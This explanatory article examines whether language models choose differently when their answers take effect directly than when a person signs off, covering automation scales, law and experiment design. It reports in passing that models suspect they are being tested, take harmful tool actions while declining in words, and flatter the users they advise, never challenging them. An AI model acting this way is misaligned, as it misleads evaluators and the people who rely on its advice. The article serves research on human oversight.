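# Whether AI systems choose differently when they decide than when they advise a human

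## The two roles, and why the distinction matters

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now take part in decisions about loans, investments, medical treatment and military targets. Whoever uses a model this way has to decide how much authority to give it. The model's choice can take effect directly, or the model can recommend something and leave the choice to a person. Leaving the choice to a person should be safer if the model's recommendations are no worse than the choices it would make with full authority, and if people notice and stop the bad ones. Psychologists and engineers have studied for decades how people treat advice from machines, often with pilots and doctors. Whether a language model's own choices change with its authority is a much newer question, and few experiments have varied only the authority.

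### One loan application, handled twice

Suppose a self-employed electrician asks a bank for €15,000 to replace her van. She earns enough over a year, but irregularly, and she missed two credit card payments last winter. The bank gives her file to a language model along with its lending rules.

In one version of the story, the model answers "refuse", the bank's software sends her a letter, and no employee ever opens the file. The model has the *decision-maker role*, which means its choice takes effect without a person's approval. In the other version, the model sends the same answer, with its reasons, to a loan officer, who reads the file and agrees or disagrees. Here the model has the *adviser role*, which means it recommends and a person makes the final choice. The officer's approval is a *sign-off*, the approval a person must give before a recommendation or proposed action takes effect.

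Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in the textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. For the electrician, the prediction might be a 12% chance that she stops repaying. The recommendation is to refuse the loan, the decision is the bank's refusal, and the execution is the letter. In the decision-maker role, the model's answer passes through all four stages without human intervention, while in the adviser role it remains a recommendation until the officer acts on it.

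The bank's procedures determine whether a model decides or advises, and the same model may be used in both roles. The model's only information about those procedures is the text it receives, which may not match what the bank does. A model told "you make the final decision" may respond to that instruction even when an employee reviews every answer, and a model that produces "recommendations" may be feeding software that carries out every one of them. The instructions can affect what the model chooses, but the bank's actual procedure determines whether anybody can stop that choice from being carried out.

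A bank can also split the roles within a single product. It might let the model approve small loans outright but send every proposed refusal to an officer, on the theory that a wrong refusal hurts the customer while a wrong approval only costs the bank money. The model would then decide approvals but only advise on refusals, so whether a human is in charge would differ from one action to another within the same system.

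### From listing options to acting alone

Several arrangements lie between "the officer decides with some help" and "the model decides", and engineers classified them long before language models existed. The best-known classification is the ten-level scale that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000 in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. It builds on a scale that Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles. The levels run from 1, where the computer gives no help, to 10, where it decides everything and ignores the human. Five steps cover the part of the scale that matters for the loan.

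| What the model does | In the loan case | If the officer does nothing | Level (of 10) | Role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lists options | Sets out a full loan, a smaller loan, a guarantor or a refusal | No letter goes out | 2–3 | Adviser |
| Recommends one | Proposes a refusal, with reasons | No letter goes out | 4 | Adviser |
| Acts if approved | Prepares the refusal and sends it once the officer clicks "approve" | No letter goes out | 5 | Adviser |
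| Acts unless vetoed | Queues the refusal and sends it at 5 p.m. unless the officer cancels it | The refusal goes out | 6 | Decision-maker |
| Acts alone | Sends the refusal | The refusal goes out | 7–10 | Decision-maker |

The line between the two roles falls between levels 5 and 6, and the middle column shows why. Up to level 5 an officer who is ill, busy or asleep blocks the refusal. From level 6 on, the same officer lets it through. Silence isn't approval, so a model that acts unless someone vetoes it is a decision-maker under the definition above. This is a slightly crude rule. An attentive officer with a whole day to cancel each refusal may exercise more real control than one who clicks "approve" three hundred times before lunch. Still, the rule has the merit that anyone can check it by looking at what the software does when nobody responds. (Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the human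 hears afterwards: always, on request, or when the computer picks the moment.)

A single scale of automation ranks the machine's authority but doesn't show which part of the work it is doing. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split a task into four functions, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. They were most cautious about high automation of the decision itself where mistakes have serious consequences.

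The split matters a good deal for the electrician. The officer might have the final choice but see only a one-page summary written by the model, which chose which bank statements to mention and described the electrician's income as "unstable". The bank would then be at level 4 on decision selection but near the top of the scale on gathering and analysis. The officer is free to disagree, but most of the information for deciding whether to do so comes from the model. The definition of the adviser role allows this arrangement, and it's probably common, since saving the officer the reading is much of the reason for using a model.

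The adviser role also covers a wide range of working relationships. *Who Does What* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviews 113 papers on decisions that people make with the help of language models and identifies 17 recurring patterns for dividing the work. The review excludes systems that bypass human intervention, so it covers only decisions with a human in the loop. The researchers also ran real clinical diagnostic cases through different patterns and found that the pattern could change what the model produced. That is some reason to expect a model's answers to depend on its role. It doesn't isolate the effect of authority, because the patterns also differ in how they frame the task, what information is exchanged and the order of the steps. But it does show that two studies can both use a model as an adviser and still give it quite different jobs.

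### How a person can misjudge a recommendation

A *decision support system* is software that analyses a situation and suggests options to a person, who then decides. The term predates language models and covers tools in medicine and aviation as well as the systems that armies now use to find targets. These systems depend on the person to tell good suggestions from bad ones, and researchers have names for both accepting bad suggestions and rejecting good ones.

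*Automation bias* is relying on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) studies how military cadets and members of the public use such recommendations. It describes automation bias as a kind of offloading, in which people monitor the system and the task less than they should and sometimes follow the system against evidence in front of them.

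An error of commission is acting on wrong guidance. For example, the model recommends refusing the electrician a loan because it has counted a debt she paid off in March. The officer could have seen the bank's confirmation of the payment in the file, but refuses the loan.

An error of omission is failing to act because the system raised no alarm. Another applicant sends in a forged payslip and the model doesn't flag it. The officer, who phoned employers before the model was introduced, approves the loan without calling. Sign-off gives rather weak protection here, because the recommendation the officer has to approve or reject doesn't mention the forgery.

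Under this definition, relying on the model is automation bias only when the officer does so "more than its accuracy warrants." Suppose an officer working alone gets 100 files in 1,000 wrong, and the model gets 40 wrong. An officer who accepts everything the model recommends will make 40 errors, all by following bad advice, but the bank's customers will be better off than before. Those 40 errors alone don't establish automation bias. We also need to know whether the officer had the information to spot some of them, and whether looking for it was worth the time. The answer is fairly clearly yes if the confirmation of payment was in the file, and probably no if the model misjudged next year's demand for electricians.

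*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite error, in which a person rejects an automated recommendation that they should have followed. The model might recommend the loan because the electrician's income, though it swings from month to month, has come to nearly the same total six years running. An officer who distrusts the model, or dislikes irregular income, refuses it. Kahn and colleagues point out that people do this even when they have evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. Their example is the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, followed their own wrong judgement. The case shows that a human override can kill people, though it is an imperfect example of algorithm aversion because a crew that believes itself under attack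 may never have weighed the system's output at all.

Kahn and colleagues argue that reducing over-reliance need not create suspicion, because automation bias and aversion are not opposite ends of one scale. Strong automation bias excludes strong aversion, they reason, but a person can have neither. Someone with well-judged trust follows good advice and rejects bad advice. That seems right for one person at one moment. But in a bank, one officer may approve everything the model recommends while another overrules it on principle, and an average across the two would look like sensible moderation.

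### The model's choice and the person's effect on it

Two separate questions follow from all this, and arguments about human oversight often run them together.

Whether the model chooses differently in the two roles and whether the person changes the outcome are separate questions, and even an excellent experiment on one can leave the other unaddressed. To study the first, researchers give the model the same files with and without final authority and compare its refusals as decision-maker with the refusals it recommends as adviser. This requires no loan officer. To study the second, they compare the model's recommendations with the bank's final decisions. They can do this without a language model by giving loan officers recommendations that an experimenter wrote in advance, some of them deliberately wrong.

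The two are easily confused. Suppose a bank's model decides 1,000 applications and wrongly refuses 40 creditworthy people. The bank decides that this is too many, so it puts an officer in charge and makes the model an adviser.

If the model's recommendations match its earlier decisions and the officer corrects 10 of the 40 wrongful refusals, 30 people still lose out, and the change has helped. Most people have this result in mind when they ask for a human in the loop. But suppose the model recommends refusal more often when its instructions mention that somebody else will check, and it wrongly recommends refusing 60 people. If the officer corrects 15 of those, 45 people lose out. The officer has caught more errors than in the first case, but five more customers lose out than when the model acted alone.

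Or suppose the model is more careful as an adviser and wrongly recommends only 25 refusals. The officer signs off on every recommendation without reading it. Wrong refusals fall from 40 to 25, and the bank credits the officer's oversight, which had no effect. The bank can't detect this mistake from its totals, because they combine changes in the model's choices with changes made by the officer.

In each case the officer can also add errors by turning down people whom the model rightly recommended approving, so the rescue rate alone can overstate how much the officer helps. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models shift in either direction and how many bad recommendations real people stop. The invented numbers show only that answering one of these questions does not answer the other.

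### Where the law draws the line

Legislators and regulators have already built the distinction into binding rules, though they don't all put the line in the same place.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, authorising laws and explicit consent. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the article clearly covers the electrician's letter from the software, but apparently not a refusal by the loan officer.

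In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed that escape. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored the applicant. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. On that reasoning, whether a model counts as making the decision depends much more on how people use its advice than on whether it is called an adviser. The text of Article 22 may also change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that a European Commission proposal would move it away from "a prohibition with limited exceptions". In March 2026 EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted that a compromise text from the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to drop the change.

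Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems, including most that assess individuals' creditworthiness, to design for human involvement. They must enable the people in charge to override the output and to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026 for uses such as lending, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for lending to December 2027 and for regulated products to August 2028.

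The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) governs autonomy in American weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention, and it counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it. This distinction matches the line between levels 5 and 6. Certain autonomous weapons need senior approval before development and again before fielding. Neither kind automatically needs a sign-off for each shot. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the standard is "appropriate human judgment over the use of force". According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that.

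In the United States, medical software that advises a clinician can fall outside device regulation. Under a 2016 statute, such software isn't a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so need not rely primarily on it. A program that recommends antibiotics without giving reasons would fail this condition, even if a doctor signs every prescription. The Food and Drug Administration describes how it applies the condition in its guidance on clinical decision support, which it finalised in 2022 and revised in January 2026.

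## How to measure whether the role changes the choice

Suppose the bank suspects that its model recommends more refusals when an officer is going to check them. The bank needs a controlled comparison to test this. Comparing last year's decisions with this year's recommendations won't settle the question, because the applicants, the lending rules and perhaps the model itself have changed.

### Building a matched pair

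A *matched pair* is two prompts that are identical except for who holds final authority. For the electrician's loan, the bank could build one like this:

1. Write the case once. Both prompts contain the same bank statements, the same two missed card payments and the same lending rules, word for word.
2. Change only the sentence that assigns authority. The decision-maker version might read "Your answer takes effect immediately, and no employee reviews it." The adviser version might read "Your answer goes to a loan officer, who makes the final decision."
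3. Keep the options and the answer format fixed. In both versions the model must reply with one word, "approve" or "refuse".
4. Run each prompt many times. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce "approve" on one run and "refuse" on the next.
5. Compare the refusal rates.

Both versions use the word "answer" on purpose. If one prompt asked for a "decision" and the other for a "recommendation", the bank couldn't tell whether the authority or the vocabulary had moved the result. (A bank that uses those words in its real prompts may want to test them anyway. It would then be measuring the whole package.)

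The *role effect* is the rate at which a model picks an option as decision-maker minus the rate at which it recommends that option as adviser, on the same cases:

role effect = P(refuse | decision-maker) − P(refuse | adviser)

With many files, the bank calculates this difference for each file and takes the average. A positive number means the model refuses more often when its answer is final. In the earlier example, the model wrongly refused 40 per 1,000 applicants as decision-maker and 60 as adviser, so the role effect is 4% − 6%, or −2 percentage points. The average can be near zero even when authority changes the model's choices, because the model could become stricter with the self-employed and more lenient with everyone else.

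In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) came close to this design. Du gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus two people's ratings of five options and asked for a joint choice. In the main cases, two sensible rules, taking the highest total and protecting the less happy person, favoured different options. The user either kept the right to choose between such rules, gave it to the model, or didn't mention it. When the user kept that right, GPT named a single option in one response out of 1,200, and the other two models never did. When the user gave it to the model, all three named a single option every time.

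That is about as large a difference as an experiment can produce, but the prompts nearly guaranteed it, because the version in which the user kept control also told the model to ask before making a final recommendation. The comparison between saying nothing and delegating is more informative. With artificial ratings, delegation raised the share of highest-total choices by 22 points for Qwen and 9 for Claude, and lowered it by 14 for GPT. With real film ratings, delegation again raised the share for Qwen and Claude, while GPT showed no reliable change. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the role, because the delegating prompt also asked for a short explanation. All three prompts also asked for a recommendation, so the models were advisers throughout. Du varied their authority over the method, but none of their choices took effect by itself.

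### How many runs, and of what

Suppose a model wrongly recommends refusal in 10% of cases as adviser and wrongly refuses in 15% as decision-maker. An experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting that rise (80% "power") and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. The usual approximation for comparing two proportions, which the software library *evalci* (2026) also uses for model evaluations, gives the number of runs per role:

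n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

The 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for the 5% significance level and 80% power. The middle bracket measures the random scatter in the two rates. Because the gap at the end is squared, small effects require many more runs. Detecting the two-point gap in the bank's story, 4% against 6%, would take roughly 1,860 runs per role, more than the bank's 1,000 applications could supply.

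These runs have to be independent, so repeating one case many times is not enough. If the bank ran the electrician's file 680 times in each role, it would get a very precise answer about the electrician but learn almost nothing about the next applicant. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore states its sample-size formula in terms of independent questions, however many answers a model gives to each.

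Repeated runs on the same file tend to be alike, so they carry less information than the same number of independent runs. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard correction. The "design effect" is 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of runs per case and ρ measures how alike the runs of one case are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 68 loan files, ten runs each and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 680 runs carry about as much information as 680 / 5.5 ≈ 124 independent ones.

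The programming study *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran each of 36 tasks 13 times, for 468 paired comparisons per model, but its statistical power still depended on the 36 tasks. The smallest difference in correctness it could reliably detect ranged from 3 to 21 points across models, so an experiment of that size would probably miss a five-point role effect with some models.

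Matching reduces the number of files needed, because each file is compared with itself. Suppose that when the model decides instead of advising, it switches from "approve" to "refuse" on 8% of creditworthy files and from "refuse" to "approve" on 3%. The gap is still five points, but about 340 files, each run once per role, would be enough to detect it.

Repeated runs are still important for measuring how often a model's choice changes when the prompt doesn't. When Du reran an identical prompt, the choice changed in 8% of cases for GPT, 10% for Qwen and 20% for Claude. Choices also vary between runs in nuclear crisis scenarios. If a file gets "approve" in one role and "refuse" in the other, we can't tell from a single run of each whether authority contributed to the difference.

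### Job titles and other people's opinions

Real decision-maker and adviser prompts usually differ in more than who has the authority to decide. A decision-maker prompt may begin "You are the bank's chief credit officer", while the adviser prompt begins "You are a helpful assistant". The adviser prompt may also mention what the human officer already plans to do, which there is no reason to include when the AI system decides.

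The clinical experiment by Chappidi and colleagues suggests how much such details matter. They took 100 radiology reports on patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), half of whom had a clot. They had removed reports that used the word "embolism" or its variants, which left the harder cases. They asked one model, GPT-4o, for a verdict on every report under seven prompts, with its randomness setting at zero.

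| What the prompt asked | Accuracy | Clots missed (of 50) | False alarms (of 50) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is there a clot? | 93% | 6 | 1 |
| The same, with an explanation | 93% | 7 | 0 |
| The same, after "You are a doctor" | 94% | 6 | 0 |
| A doctor found a clot. Is there one? | 94% | 5 | 1 |
| A doctor found no clot. Is there one? | 90% | 10 | 0 |
| An AI model found a clot. Is that accurate? | 95% | 3 | 2 |
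| An AI model found no clot. Is that accurate? | 87% | 6 | 7 |

The job title made almost no difference here, but the doctor's opinion did. GPT-4o agreed with the doctor on 60% of reports when the prompt said the doctor had found no clot, and on 46% when it said the doctor had found one. A perfect reader would have agreed half the time in both conditions. There were only six reports on which GPT-4o sided with the doctor whichever verdict the prompt attributed to them, but on those six, the sentence about the doctor's opinion decided the diagnosis.

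None of the seven prompts told GPT-4o who would make the final decision, so the experiment can't measure a role effect. It also tested only one model, from 2024. It is useful as a warning about prompts that include a human's plan. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) supports this warning, reporting that in forced choices between two answers, models gave more weight to a judgement labelled as a human expert's than to one labelled as another language model's. If the bank's adviser prompt mentions that the officer is inclined to refuse, a higher refusal rate may only reflect agreement with the officer.

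### Comparing answers of different kinds

A role comparison also fails if the researcher measures different things in the two roles. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that models gave human experts higher trust ratings than algorithms. But when the models had to bet on which would predict better, they favoured the algorithm in 35 of 48 combinations of model and task, and the human in only three. A researcher who took a trust rating from the adviser and a bet from the decision-maker would therefore find a reversal even if the authority to decide had no effect.

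A more common mismatch is that the adviser answers in prose, which lets it avoid choosing, while the decision-maker has to pick. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) put 220 contested questions to six models, sometimes as a forced choice between two positions and sometimes as a request for advice. When asked for advice on public policy, Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer both reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies. The forced choices revealed a difference between them, with Muse taking a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%.

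When an adviser hedges, the direction of the measured role effect can depend on how the hedged answers are counted. Suppose the decision-maker refuses 15 of 100 applicants, while the adviser recommends refusing 10, recommends approving 50, and writes "it depends" for the other 40. The adviser's refusal rate is 10% of all applicants, which looks more lenient than the decision-maker's 15%, but nearly 17% of the 60 applicants for whom it made a recommendation, which looks stricter. Researchers can address this by forcing a choice in both roles, or by offering "no recommendation" as an explicit option in both and reporting it separately.

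Pradhan and colleagues also varied whose problem it was. Some prompts described a situation that anyone might face, and others said that the user was facing it now. The models followed the user's stated leaning less when the user was facing the situation, by an average of half a point on a scale that runs to 4. The models advised in both cases, so presenting a problem as general or as someone's own can change the answer even when the role stays the same.

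The biggest mismatch is between a written answer and a *tool call*, a command that the model issues and other software carries out. The experiments on this mismatch use harmful requests, which a model can decline in words and still act on. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared the two formats across 2,304 prompts. In the worst case, the gap was 66% of the requests that the model had declined in chat. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), about a third of the harmful tool calls came with a written refusal in the same turn. If the adviser writes an answer and the decision-maker issues a command, a difference between their choices could therefore come from the format rather than the authority to decide. Both should issue the same command, submitting "approve" or "refuse", and the prompt should tell the model whether the software will carry it out or forward it to the officer.

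### How much wording alone can do

Even perfectly matched prompts differ in wording, and wording alone can change what a model chooses. Robinson and Burden (2025), in *Framing the Game*, tested this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. They had a language model write stories with this structure, 100 for each combination of topic, setting and relationship between the players. Then they asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 what they would do.

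GPT-4o cooperated 59% of the time on average in both real-world and imaginary settings, but the effect of the setting varied widely between sets of stories. In stories about allies in fifth-century politics, its cooperation fell from 98% in real settings to 37% in imaginary ones. In another set of political stories, it cooperated more in imaginary settings.

Some of this may come from the plots, since every combination had its own newly written stories. In one part of the experiment, Robinson and Burden kept each story fixed and presented it twice, with cooperation as option A and then as option B. Swapping the letters changed the decision in 15% of cases for Llama and Claude and 21% for GPT-4o. Both rates are larger than the five-point role effect in the sample-size example, even though the letters should not affect the choice.

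All three models date from 2024, but newer evidence is also concerning. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that the average model was more than twice as likely to pick a premium product when the wording suggested pleasure as when it suggested practical use. Unlike a swapped letter, that wording carries information, since somebody buying a treat might reasonably spend more.

So a role experiment needs to vary the order of the options in the same way for both roles, and to phrase the authority sentence in several ways. It also needs a control pair that differs only in a detail unrelated to authority, such as the weekday on which the electrician applied. If changing the weekday moves the refusal rate by four points and changing the authority sentence moves it by five, the bank has learned little about the effect of authority.

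### What a role label can't establish

A benchmark can label its cases "adviser" and "agent" without measuring the effect of the role. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee, Calcott and colleagues, 2025), for example, contains 1,000 moral dilemmas. The model advises a person in 58.6% of them and acts on its own in 41.4%.

The adviser and agent cases differ in subject and stakes as well as role. Most of the adviser cases come from a collection of everyday problems, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked. Most of the agent cases come from a collection about AI risk, such as whether a research system should bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Both groups also include dilemmas from experts' case studies.

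*MoReBench* also doesn't score choices. Moral philosophers and other ethics specialists wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about these dilemmas, and another language model checks which ones a response meets. Two models could reach opposite conclusions and both score well, so the benchmark provides no choice rate to put into the role-effect formula.

Across 14 models, the reasoning that models produced before answering averaged 54.5 out of 100 on adviser cases and 55.8 on agent cases, while their final answers averaged 72.6 on adviser cases and 71.9 on agent cases. A reader could easily mistake these scores for evidence that authority has an effect, in either direction. When Chiu and colleagues grouped the same preliminary reasoning by the source of the dilemmas, the AI-risk collection scored 2.2 points above the everyday one, a wider gap than the 1.3 points between roles.

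Who wrote the test material can matter far more than that. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added extra options to moral dilemmas, some written by people and some by GPT-5. Fifteen models chose the added options 41% of the time when people had written them and 82% when GPT-5 had. Human participants barely distinguished between the two kinds. No dilemma came with both sets of options, so the paper calls its comparison descriptive and draws no causal conclusion. The comparison between *MoReBench*'s two roles should also be treated as descriptive rather than causal.

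The benchmark's scores also depend on how its criteria are worded. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined the 11,450 criteria for its 500 public dilemmas. The experts had been told to write criteria that describe what most good responses would include, without depending on one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked each criterion against that rule and proposed rewrites, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. This process changed 44% of the criteria and raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

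Zhu and Lazar conclude that the original scores understated how well models reason about morality. That may be right, but looser criteria are also easier to meet, and a small model, Gemma 3 4B, scored 89 on the rewritten version. Either way, the wording of the criteria matters for comparing roles, because rewording them moved scores by 18 points, while the gap between adviser and agent cases is about one point. If overly specific criteria were even slightly more common in one group of cases, they could create that gap or hide a real one.

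### When the model suspects a test

Even with a carefully matched pair of prompts, a model's reasoning may not stay in the role it is given. In one of *MoReBench*'s published examples, the prompt makes the model the decision-maker, as an AI system that manages medical supplies in a pandemic and must either give tests away or sell them cheaply to fund better ones. Qwen3-30B-A3B's reasoning includes an early remark that the user seems to be testing which of the two the AI would put first. It later drifts back towards the role of adviser: "Maybe the AI can't unilaterally decide - it should recommend options to human stakeholders."

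If a model suspects it is being evaluated more often in one role than in the other, that would distort the measured role effect. This might happen, because a prompt that gives a chatbot sole control of a country's test supply is harder to believe than one that asks for its opinion. Researchers who can read the model's reasoning can count how often it mentions an evaluation in each role, though a model can treat a prompt as an evaluation without writing that down. They can also ask the model at the end of each run who it thought had the final say. Discarding the runs that show suspicion is risky because they may also be the ones where authority matters most.

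## Financial decisions: the model as investor and as adviser

People who have put money into a failing project often put in more, even when the same money would earn more elsewhere. Psychologists call this *escalation of commitment*, and economists call much the same mistake the sunk-cost fallacy. In 1976 Barry Staw demonstrated it by asking people to divide a company's research budget between two divisions. They were most likely to keep backing a failing division if they had chosen it themselves.

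Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran versions of Staw's task 6,500 times with o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The model was the investor in one version and advised an investor in another. Several other things changed along with the role, so directly comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the role's effect.

### Funding a failing division

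In the investor version, o4-mini played the decision-maker, a financial executive. It had $10 million of research money to give to one of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products, and ten years of financial figures to inform the choice. After learning how the chosen division had performed over the next five years, the model had to split another $20 million between the two. In half of the 2,000 runs, the model had made the first choice itself, and the prompt included a warning that its job depended on sound judgement. In the other half, it played a new executive who had inherited a predecessor's choice.

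| Who chose the division first | Average it then received after bad results | Average it then received after good results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

So o4-mini based its allocations on the divisions' results. It gave the failing division about half a million dollars less when it had chosen that division itself, whereas Staw found that people gave more. In those 500 runs, the failing division never got more than $8 million of the $20 million.

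The adviser version also had 2,000 runs. The company's financial vice-president had made the first investment alone, and the model came in afterwards as a consultant. After the model saw five years of results, the vice-president asked for advice on a plan for the new $20 million, which was either to keep funding the same division or to switch to the other one.

Barkett and colleagues report how often the model gave its "support", but they use the word in two senses. Sometimes it means agreeing with the vice-president's plan. Elsewhere it means favoring escalation, which is giving more money to the original division whatever the vice-president proposed. The two senses agree when the vice-president wants to keep funding the division, but they are opposites when the vice-president wants to switch.

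| Results so far | The vice-president's plan | Reported "support" | If that means agreeing with the plan | If that means backing the original division |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | Keep funding | 0% | Never agrees to stay with a failure | Never backs a failure |
| Bad | Switch | 12.6% | Rarely agrees to leave a failure | Rarely backs a failure |
| Good | Keep funding | 5.6% | Rarely agrees to stay with a success | Rarely backs a success |
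| Good | Switch | 85.8% | Usually agrees to leave a success | Usually backs a success |

Neither reading describes a sensible adviser. If "support" means agreement, the model opposed both staying with a failing division and leaving it, but agreed with abandoning a successful one. If it means backing the original division, the model behaved sensibly after bad results but contradicted the vice-president after good ones, whichever way the vice-president leaned. Perhaps the model often recommended splitting the money, as it did when it was the investor, and the scoring counted a split as no support. That would explain the three low numbers if "support" means agreement, but not the 85.8%. The paper's account of the study doesn't give the scoring rule, so it's unclear which reading is right.

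Even a clear table wouldn't be enough to measure the effect of role, because the investor's result is a dollar amount ($4.65 million) and the adviser's is a percentage of supportive replies. Only the adviser saw a human's plan. The adviser also had no part in the original investment, so the fairest comparison is with the executive who inherited the failing division and gave it $5.18 million, rather than with the one who had chosen it.

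The two roles can still be roughly compared. After bad results, the adviser never supported a plan to keep funding the failing division, and the investor that had picked the division never gave it more than 40% of the money. Since both roles avoided the mistake every time, the case may have been too easy to reveal a difference between them. A better test would use divisions with mixed results, ask both roles to split the $20 million, leave out the vice-president's plan, and change only who approves the split.

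### How far the story moves the same model

In another experiment, Barkett and colleagues had two copies of the model exchange three rounds of messages before deciding. In every run, the chosen division had done badly. In 249 runs, one copy was a vice-president with sole authority and the other was its adviser, and 46.2% of these pairs escalated. In 251 runs, the two were equals who decided jointly, and 99.2% escalated. The lone investor, by contrast, never gave even half of the money to a failing division that it had chosen itself. The results cover only each pair's final decision, so they don't show whether the adviser recommended escalating or argued against it.

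One column of these results must also be wrong. It gives the average share of money that went to Consumer Products as 0.462 when one copy had authority, 0.992 when the copies were equals, and 0.487 overall. With groups of 249 and 251, the first two figures would average 0.728, not 0.487. Those two figures are identical to the escalation rates, and the overall escalation rate is 72.8%, so the table probably repeats the escalation rates in the wrong column. The reported significance test matches the escalation counts, which suggests that the error affects only the shares.

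The last experiment kept the model as the decision-maker but gave it a personal stake. Its character had championed the failing division for two decades, held stock options tied to it, was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. Over 2,000 runs, the model gave that division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget. As the ordinary investor, it had given a failing division 23%. Since the model was the decision-maker in both cases, the difference of 46 percentage points came from the added biography and the other changes to the task.

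Some of that may not be escalation, because somebody whose options depend on a division has a selfish reason to fund it, whatever they spent in the past. The 2,000 runs also contain less information than a sample of that size usually would, because at least half of them gave one of just two answers. The lower quartile and the median were both 64.61%, and the upper quartile and the maximum were both 83.60%.

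Other evidence on sunk costs is mixed. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found essentially no effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, in any of twelve conditions. But *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned money already spent.

The type of model may matter. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models choices between gambles. Leading reasoning models' choices closely matched those that maximise the expected payoff, with correlations of 0.86 or more. For conversational models the correlation was below 0.5, and their choices shifted with the order of the options and with whether the wording stressed gains or losses. Since o4-mini is a reasoning model, its steadiness as a lone investor is weak evidence of how a bank's conversational assistant would behave.

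### Giving away £97

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave a newer model both roles in a donation experiment and then put it in real conversations. They entered people in a lottery for a real £97 prize and asked how much of it each person would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some people first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The final sample was 572, including the human advisers.

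When asked directly as a participant, the model gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 runs, and it did the same when asked as an adviser. The measured role effect is therefore zero, but £97 was the maximum, so the model could not have given more in either role. Twenty identical answers are also compatible with a model that answers differently up to about 14% of the time.

ChatGPT-5.5 named an amount in 64% of the conversations, and those suggestions averaged £36.7. Human advisers named one in 33%, averaging £35.9. The model's typical suggestion was about £60 lower in the conversations than in the direct test, even though it was an adviser in both.

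Maier and colleagues think the model accommodated the people it advised, and their transcripts fit that explanation. People had stated a provisional donation before the chat, and many mentioned it. The model affirmed what the person intended in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and it never openly challenged anyone. Human advisers could arrive at similar amounts without flattery because they came from the same population as the people they advised.

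Telling a model that it is an adviser and letting it advise somebody are therefore different manipulations. A researcher who ran only the direct test would correctly report that the label made no difference, and might then predict that the chatbot would urge everyone to give everything away. The drop to £36.7 also doesn't show the effect of authority, because a model that manages somebody's charitable giving might also discuss it with them for ten minutes before sending the money itself. To isolate authority, an experiment would need to use the same conversation in both roles and change only the final step.

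The advice seems to have had little effect on how much people donated. Final donations averaged £25.8 after talking to the model, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But the evidence that AI advice had no effect is weak, and it could have reduced donations by several pounds compared with no advice.

### Choosing for somebody else

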